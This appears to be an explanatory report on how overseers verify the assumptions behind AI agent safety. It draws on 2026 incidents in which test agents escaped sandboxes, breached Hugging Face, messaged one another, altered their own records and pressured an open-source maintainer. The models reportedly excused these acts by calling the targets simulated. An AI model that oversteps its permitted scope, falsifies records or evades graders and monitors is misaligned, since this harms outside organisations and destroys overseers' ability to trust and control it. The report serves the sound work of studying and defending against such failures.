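Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. In July, Anthropic pointed out that only the newest of the three models stopped, but cautioned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The replays suggest that model may have stopped by luck.

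In August, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

The rate of six runs in 141,006 is not an estimate of q, the probability of failure if the trusted fact is false, because the larger number counts runs in which a model could have obtained access, whether or not it did. A better guide is a simulated test that Anthropic built to resemble the Mythos 5 incident, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. With q at 0.8, a 1% doubt about "no network" would add 0.8 percentage points to the risk, close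 to the 1 point an overseer would add by cautiously setting q to 1. The models in this test were under instructions to hack something, in a scenario that Anthropic chose because it had already gone wrong once, so q should be much lower for an ordinary coding task.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI trusted that its agents could not reach the internet, that they could not contact one another, and that the records of what they did were reliable. The coding agent's overseer trusted nearly the same three facts in the 256-scenario example.

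In July, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from other systems. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents reached the internet, contacted one another and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

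OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The report draws on a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist.

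The agents were trying to cheat. Many had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way. They had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automatic grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. They had drawn their belief from the published paper about the benchmark, but OpenAI wasn't using such a grader.

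Unlike Anthropic's models, these agents did not generally excuse the attack as part of a simulation. They often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents active during the main phase quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

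OpenAI had evidence against two of the trusted facts well before the attack. In May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the ExploitGym agents and their messages, and advised that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights this decision. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. It rebuilt the service, fixed the weakness they had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown weakness.

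The repair had removed one way the "no network" assumption could fail, but had not ruled out others. Incident responders also didn't yet understand how significant the messages between agents were. Part of the company therefore had evidence that the agents were not separate, while the tests still assumed they were.

### What supported each fact, and how it failed

The table lists the trusted facts in both cases. Its third column is partly an inference from the gaps that the companies described afterwards.

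| Trusted fact | Support | What went unchecked | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no internet access | An understanding with the company that built the tests | Whether an attack could reach a real organisation | It was false from the start |
| OpenAI: no internet access | Network controls and restrictions on the shared service | The agents' reasoning while the tests ran | Agents made it false |
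| OpenAI: separate agents | One sandbox per agent | What many agents could achieve together | The shared service always allowed contact, and agents began to use it |
| OpenAI: reliable records | Automatic logging | Whether each recorded action was the one the agent took | Agents made it false in places |

An assumption that is false from the start is much easier to catch. Anthropic or Irregular would probably have found the error by trying to open an outside web page from the test machines. The same check could have misled OpenAI, whose timeline lists three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, all of which failed. From three failures, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 63% of such attempts would succeed. Even thousands of attempts would have tested only the methods used, and the agents were searching for new ones.

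Like the coding agent's overseer, OpenAI needed an induction to show that the agents would stay offline, and it holds only if nothing an agent can do while offline can turn the network on. A weakness already in the software made that condition false before any agent exploited it. The agents may well have been offline on 7 July, but they did not stay offline, and the safety of the tests depended on that.

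The assumption that agents were isolated from one another had even weaker support. In May, agents had left one another messages using permissions that OpenAI had given them for another purpose, without exploiting any weakness. Separate sandboxes made contact less likely but not impossible. Agents were not isolated from earlier agents either. On 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model, in another test run, regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

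The tests also assumed that the agents could solve their tasks in the intended way, which the table does not list. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In Anthropic's incidents, two of the models started looking elsewhere after they failed to reach the intended target. An overseer who listed only facts about networks and logs would have missed this assumption, which affected how hard the agents tried to get around both.

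### Why the safeguards failed together

As in the coding agent's case, if three independent facts are each 99% certain, the chance that all three are false is one in a million. At OpenAI, agents had reached the internet and contacted one another by the end of 8 July, and by the end of 9 July at least 30 had altered parts of their own records.

One reason is that "no internet access" and "separate agents" both depended on the same internal service, so a weakness in that service could make both false. One failure can also make another more likely. Once OpenAI's agents were in contact, for example, they shared tools for altering their records. If the first of three facts has a 1% chance of being false, and each failure gives the next a 50% chance, the chance that all three fail is 0.25%. That is 2,500 times the chance if the facts were independent and each had a 1% chance of being false.

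Contact between agents was especially dangerous because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20,000 agents and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way to the internet. If they never communicate, there is still about an 86% chance that at least one succeeds, but only about two get out on average. If they can communicate, a single discovery can let out every agent that hears of it. Separation therefore limited the damage from a failure of "no internet access", but agents began to exchange messages about 16 hours after they first got back onto the internet.

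Contact also made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their chances at their own task. A test of one agent working alone would not have measured the group's ability, so an inability argument based on that test would have depended on the agents being isolated from each other.

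Overseers need reliable records to find out that something else has failed, which makes records different from the other two facts. Wijk and colleagues found falsified actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the falsifications they found were small tests that were easy to spot, and they couldn't rule out larger or subtler ones, which would be harder to detect. The agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that the agents tried to hide anything from people.

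OpenAI reports, more reassuringly, that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. However, Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. These statements can both be true if the graders and monitors use different logs, or if OpenAI means that the evidence of tampering remained visible. An overseer would be safer assuming that an agent's record of its own actions may be wrong in places, and comparing it with a record that the agent can't reach.

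The investigators also had to take some facts on trust. OpenAI chose the period the data covered, and nearly all of the data came from 7 July or later. It assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, but most appeared to be missing a small amount of activity, and some seemed to have been cut off early. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the investigators' report, though they state that they disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. They could not question the research model. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it, although the same model had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often accepted the reasoning in a transcript uncritically. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have.

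After the incidents, Anthropic tested whether a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have caught them. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled it too. The same false belief therefore undermined both the model's own restraint and, in the test, the check on its reasoning. Anthropic found that another set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

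All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, so they are not independent evidence about the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues that they reflect a problem in the supply chain for AI tests rather than four separate model failures. This fairly describes how the models got online, but it doesn't explain why they kept going once they had good evidence of where they were.

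### The UK test with deliberate internet access

The agents in the British case were not isolated from the internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, explains that testers allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The testers treated it as a trusted fact that the agents would not use the connection against real people. This assumption rested partly on the models' safety training, and AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid such behaviour explicitly.

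AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure one of its maintainers. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox into AISI's other systems.

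AISI in effect tested the scenarios that Anthropic and OpenAI excluded, so its results give a rough idea of how agents behave when the "no network" assumption is false. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%, and the other five models in none of 44. These rates count attempts, most of which did no damage, so the probability of serious harm is lower. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used material that another had left for them.

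An error in some prompts led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, which may have pushed them towards forbidden ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had the information needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI's assumption had gone out of date. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. A fixed review date might have helped, but a rule that reopened the question for every clearly stronger model would have fitted the problem better. AISI no longer grants internet access by default. (The next section covers what all three organisations changed.)

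The three organisations also took very different amounts of time to notice. AISI's security staff saw unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began and stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. OpenAI received the decisive alert 11 days after its agents got back onto the internet. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. AISI credits its detection to general security monitoring rather than anything designed for the test, so it may have been lucky. Its staff did at least know the agents were online.

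### Operational failure or misalignment?

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators asked whether the incidents were a publicity stunt for powerful models. The timing makes this unlikely in OpenAI's case. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an unknown attacker, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

A more serious disagreement is about what went wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models' goals and conduct were mostly not at fault. The models had done their assigned task and had reasonable grounds to think the targets were simulated. If that was right, learning that the targets were real should have stopped them.

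Anthropic tested this and withdrew its July interpretation in September. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action from the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. With added evidence, the share of replays in which the model admitted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Telling it plainly that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

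Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It also regrets making such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

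In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of the British incident. In simulated versions of it, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Otherwise, a model could excuse almost anything it did in a test by calling the test a simulation.

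The two readings are compatible because they explain different terms in the risk formula. Operational mistakes explain why the "no internet access" assumption was false, and misalignment explains why so much went wrong as a result. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which means making containment reliable enough that safety does not depend on a low q.

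OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned but calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own findings make that combination look less surprising. The improvised messages went back to May, and training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment, which became more common during one training run. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to early signals.

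OpenAI also argues that customers face much less risk. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software from OpenAI's products cut their tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. That would be a large reduction in q. The agents in July ran without those protections because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities and relied on the isolation to make that safe.

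## How to keep checking the facts that exclusions rest on

One OpenAI team saw an agent exchange messages with others, but for weeks afterwards OpenAI kept running its hacking tests on the assumption that the agents were separate. An overseer is less likely to miss such a contradiction if someone is responsible for each trusted fact for as long as exclusions depend on it. The overseer records each fact and the scenarios it excludes, ranks it against the other facts, tests it, watches for signs of change, sets an expiry date and prepares a fallback.

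### Writing down the fact and what it excludes

Organisations often forget what they have assumed. RAND, an American research institute, built a planning method around this problem. James Dewar's book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making or never expected to fail.

A written entry for the coding agent's "no network" fact would list the 128 scenarios it excludes, the evidence for it, the date of the last check and the person responsible. The wording needs care, because "no network" could mean that the machine has no networking hardware, that it has no route to the internet, or that it can reach only an internal service, as was the case with OpenAI's sandboxes. Somebody who read "no connection except to the package service" would have been more likely to ask what that service could reach.

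"Isolated" was a simplification in that case, and simplifications need their own entries. In their August 2026 paper on understanding in safety decisions, Barrett and colleagues borrow the term "felicitous falsehood" for a statement that is strictly untrue but useful for reasoning. They want safety cases to declare these falsehoods and show that each is "true enough" for the decision being made. For example, an overseer might treat the coding agent's three trusted facts as independent although one configuration file controls them all. That is true enough for estimating the chance that all three are true, but it can lead the overseer to underestimate the chance that all three are false by a factor of 10,000.

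Barrett and colleagues judged the search for these falsehoods one of the most valuable additions to current practice. They worry that AI can now produce safety documents that look coherent but that nobody understands, so they also devised tests of whether a decision-maker can explain, challenge and revise the case. Nobody has yet taken those tests, and the coding-agent trial concerned a fictional company. Barrett and colleagues add that attacks on the assurance process can lead to harm, which is a good reason to keep the list of trusted facts where the agent can't edit it.

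Companies' published policies fall far short of this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 review that faulted one policy for leaving its assumptions unstated, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a limit, nobody can decide whether the doubt about a trusted fact is small enough. Some companies had also weakened their commitments between versions without clear justification.

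These scores measure what companies had written by the end of 2025, which may differ from what they did. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, so a company takes on some legal risk by making specific commitments. Even so, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as something to work towards.

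### Ranking facts by what depends on them and how easily they break

In Dewar's five-step method, planners list the assumptions behind a plan, pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, choose warning signs called signposts, take "shaping" actions, and take "hedging" actions. *Assumption-Based Planning*, from the newsletter The Lateral Lens, defines an assumption as load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false. Mind Tools, a management-training site, notes that a plan built around certain people depends on their being available, and that a plan tied to a specific date may be very vulnerable.

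In the risk formula, x corresponds to a fact's vulnerability and q corresponds to its load, so the overseer can rank facts by qx. The following figures for the coding agent are invented.

| Trusted fact | Doubt (x) | Risk if false (q) | Contribution (qx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 1% | 25% | 0.25% |
| The logs cannot be altered | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| No contact with other agents | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |

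Each of these facts halves the list, so counting scenarios would not rank them. "No network" ranks first by the product, although the overseer doubts it least. The other two tie, but the logs should come second because the overseer uses them to check the other facts. If the logs are false, the 5% doubt about contact between agents may be far too low.

Shaping actions, such as removing the networking hardware, lower x by making an assumption more likely to stay true. Hedging actions, such as removing the passwords from the machine, lower q by preparing for the assumption's failure. Dewar's method was meant for organisations planning under uncertainty, and nothing in the plan was trying to make the assumptions false. An AI agent might try to, so the overseer should include the agent's own actions among the plausible events.

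### Arguing the opposite case

People who have written down a fact and its evidence tend to look for more evidence in its favour. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's 2021 method for building safety cases, counters this tendency by combining a positive view of the case with a negative view and an account of the remaining risk.

The negative view starts from defeaters, which are doubts stated as claims. For "no network", one defeater is "the machine has a second network card". Somebody looks for evidence for and against each claim. If the evidence refutes the claim, the refutation goes on file so that later reviewers don't repeat the work. If the evidence supports the claim, the overseer must repair the argument or put the excluded scenarios back on the list. A doubt that nobody can settle stays on file and counts towards x.

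A counter-case is a complete argument for the opposite conclusion. For example, one person argues, as strongly as the evidence allows, that the agent can reach the internet. This can expose omissions that a search for faulty steps would miss. Every step in the argument for OpenAI's isolation may have looked sound, since each agent did have its own sandbox. Someone arguing that the agents could get out would have had to ask what else was connected to those sandboxes, and would probably have found the shared service. For the 737 MAX, a counter-case to "pilots respond promptly" would have had to list everything else that might be demanding the pilots' attention.

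Barrett and colleagues also treat a decision-maker's unease as a clue that a defeater is missing. That seems a sensible reason to ask further questions, but an overseer learns nothing about missing defeaters from feeling comfortable.

### Testing directly and auditing records

The most direct test usually takes the least effort. A script can try to open an outside web page in a few seconds, and if a connection is simply open, the first attempt will normally succeed. Records of past runs are a much less efficient way to find an open connection, because they reveal it only if the model also did something visibly wrong.

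Anthropic's July review searched 141,006 runs and found incidents in six. If an auditor had instead read n of those runs, chosen at random, the chance of missing all six would be about (1 − n/141,006)^6, and the chance of finding at least one would be 1 minus that.

| Runs read | Chance of finding at least one of the six |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 55,000 | 95% |
| 141,006 | 100% |

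Reading 55,000 runs at five minutes each would take one person more than two years. That would still be a poor way to find every incident, because four of the six incident runs belonged to the same incident. The Mythos 5 incident occupied a single run, so an auditor would have to read 95% of the records, or about 134,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing it. These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every incident run they read. An auditor who overlooked one in five would need to read about 69,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

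A random sample with no incidents is only weak evidence that the full set has none. If 1,000 random runs contain no incident, the 3/n rule puts the rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so the full set could still contain up to about 420 incidents.

Sometimes an overseer can check a fact only by sampling records. AISI trusted its agents not to use the internet against real people, and no script can confirm that by inspecting a machine. Nor can a script confirm that reviewers read the code they approve. An overseer may also have only records because the test environment no longer exists or its owner won't allow inspection. Auditors can find violations more easily by reading the runs most likely to contain them, such as long runs or those in which the agent failed at its intended task. To estimate how often violations occur in the remaining runs, they need a separate random sample.

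Companies also make assumptions about their own procedures. Anthropic avoids training models on their chain of thought, because doing so might teach them to hide their real reasoning. This year it found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought. Anyone who trusted the model's written reasoning had been relying partly on a procedure that had failed. Checking the training software was a far better way to discover the failure than reading the model's answers.

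### Testing scenarios that a fact excludes

Testing the connection and auditing past runs both help estimate x. To learn about q, the overseer has to make the trusted fact false on purpose and see what the agent does.

Suppose the coding agent's overseer has run 96,000 trials on the 32 scenarios left by the three trusted facts. Another 5%, or 4,800 trials, is enough for 50 trials in each of the 96 scenarios in which exactly one fact is false. If the agent causes no failures in these trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 6% for each scenario taken separately. A 1% doubt about a single fact then adds at most about 0.06% to the risk, compared with 1% when the overseer cautiously sets q to 1. These tests are most useful for facts that the overseer is unlikely to be able to make more certain.

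A live connection would put real people at risk, as it did in the British tests, so the testers should simulate the internet and put a second barrier around the simulation. The overseer must then trust that the agent behaves in the simulation as it would on the real internet. If the agent can tell the difference, the bound applies only to its behaviour in simulations.

### Watching for signs of change

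A signpost that "no network" may no longer hold could be a change to the firewall settings, a new piece of shared software or unexplained traffic. Dewar links signposts to warning times, since a sign is of little use if it appears after the damage. In the OpenAI tests, the agents failed repeatedly at an impossible task before they looked for other ways to get the answer, so those failures would have been an early sign.

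People also need to agree beforehand on a response to each signpost. If a written entry had specified that any message between agents cancels the assumption of separation, OpenAI's staff would not have needed to judge on 27 June whether the messages they found were serious enough to stop the test.

For a small system such as the taxiing aircraft, an algorithm can use a model to calculate what the monitor should forbid. But people have to choose the signposts for a language-model agent, and they will miss some. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. An overseer should expect to add signposts during a new kind of agent's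 first weeks of use.

### Setting an expiry date

A test shows the machine's state when the test was run. Suppose that each week there is a 1% chance that an unnoticed configuration change makes "no network" false. After w weeks without a check, the chance that it has become false is 1 − 0.99^w.

| Weeks since the last check | Doubt that has built up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 13 | 12% |
| 26 | 23% |

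An overseer who wants to keep this doubt to 1% must repeat the test every week. RobotCorp's three-month window would be far too long for such a fact, though it might suit one that rarely changes. A connection test takes so little effort that the overseer can run it before every task instead of working out how often to repeat it.

Companies mostly set longer periods. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timetables for repeating evaluations as a common feature of developers' policies. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. This second requirement is more useful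 for facts about ability, because an update can make them false the same day.

Suppliers can change a model without the knowledge or control of the companies that build on it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Those companies therefore can't freeze the system they have assessed, the way an aircraft maker can after certification. Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that the case changes with the system. For claims that nobody has found a way to measure, the coding agent's owner could instead ask the supplier for advance notice of each update and suspend the affected exclusions until someone has repeated the tests.

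### Preparing a fallback

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures from unsafe ones. A faulty train that stops has failed safely. If the overseer discovers that "no network" is false, failing safely means stopping the agent, canceling its credentials and putting the 128 excluded scenarios back on the list. A developer can sometimes also undo the change. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to fool the training process, and resumed from an earlier copy.

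Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. In the RobotCorp case, Barrett and colleagues raise three challenges to the claim that the company could take the agent out of service in time: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's abilities before the case comes up for review, and code already in shipped products, which would keep running in customers' robots after the company had stopped the agent.

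Until someone tests the fallback, overseers are also taking it on trust that it works. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a rule for alerts about likely violations of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributed the delay to a failed kill switch. The August rule was sensible, but it relied on staff being able to stop a job quickly.

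OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs, described in *Control Room*. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, whether or not the researcher has written a stop function into the program. Output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. This is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start at the decision. If detection took another 15 minutes, the halt would account for only about 4% of the total delay. An agent can send out a password in much less than 35 seconds, so the coding agent's overseer still needs to keep passwords off the machine as a hedge.

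### What Anthropic and OpenAI now check

Anthropic concluded on 31 August that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It set new practices for its own hacking tests and asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the same practices.

Such tests now run without internet access by default. Before each evaluation, testers verify the configuration, confirm that the task has a solution, and have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. They supervise the model closely and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. During the test, a monitor checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the permitted scope. In Anthropic's internal tests, a classifier blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

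Anthropic also changed how prompts describe the boundary. Testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording misled the models when it turned out to be false, whereas an instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that frontier models now train without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through those layers. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models produce in research. If it detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically stops the job and calls in security staff.

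The table sets these measures against the facts they concern.

| Trusted fact | New check | What the overseer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Both companies use models to attack the isolation and monitors to stop a run | The attacking models find and report the weaknesses that matter |
| The task has a permitted solution | Anthropic's practices require testers to confirm it | The testers are right |
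| Agents are separate | OpenAI has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and strengthened isolation | No unnoticed channel remains |
| Records are reliable | OpenAI is improving how it collects and monitors security logs | The model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning |
| Outside testers keep models contained | Anthropic has asked for commitments | The testers honour them |

Continual attacks are the best of these checks because a capable model that keeps looking might find the kind of weakness that OpenAI's agents used in July, which a single connection test can't detect. But a model that wanted to keep a way out could find it and not report it, the same problem that reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found in tests of stealth. Anthropic recommends running the escape attempt inside a second sandbox, which limits the harm the model could do during the attempt but doesn't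 guarantee an honest report.

OpenAI's isolation also ends before public release. Once a model passes a safety review, staff can use it outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It then relies more on the model's alignment, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring. A script can test whether a model has internet access, but testers can only sample the model's behavior to judge whether it will misuse that access. The overseer therefore starts to rely on the fact that is harder to check just as the model gains access to more valuable systems.

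Anthropic's practices have a similar limit. They cover organisations that run hacking tests with their own software, but not customers who use models with the normal safeguards. The coding agent's owner would have to adopt the practices voluntarily.

### What the checks cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not reveal what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much computing power monitoring uses in total.

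Stopping work may cost more. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold. After the September incident, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. In the spring, it had frozen changes to all its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could cheat to obtain. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

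False alarms are harder to budget for. Suppose a monitor reads all 141,006 runs, catches almost every real incident and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. It will raise about 141 false alarms and six real ones, so only 4% of its alarms will be real. At half an hour each, the alarms will take about 74 hours to investigate, far less than the two years of reading a random audit would need. But a reviewer who has just cleared twenty false alarms may pay less attention to the next alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems in training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissal.

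OpenAI's 30-minute rule handles this better, because work pauses unless staff can show that the alarm is false. But some harmless work stops whenever staff run out of time, and researchers who lose work that way have a reason to press for a less sensitive monitor. Monitoring during training might also teach a model to avoid detection, if the model loses rewards whenever a monitor catches it. Anthropic had to adapt its classifier to avoid encouraging this.

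Reviewers' time is the scarcest of these resources, so the coding agent's overseer should spend as little of it as possible on facts that a machine can test. Before every task, a script can try to connect to the network and block the agent from starting if the connection succeeds. The reviewers can then concentrate on facts about the agent's conduct, such as whether it stays within its permissions, which they can check only by reading what it did.
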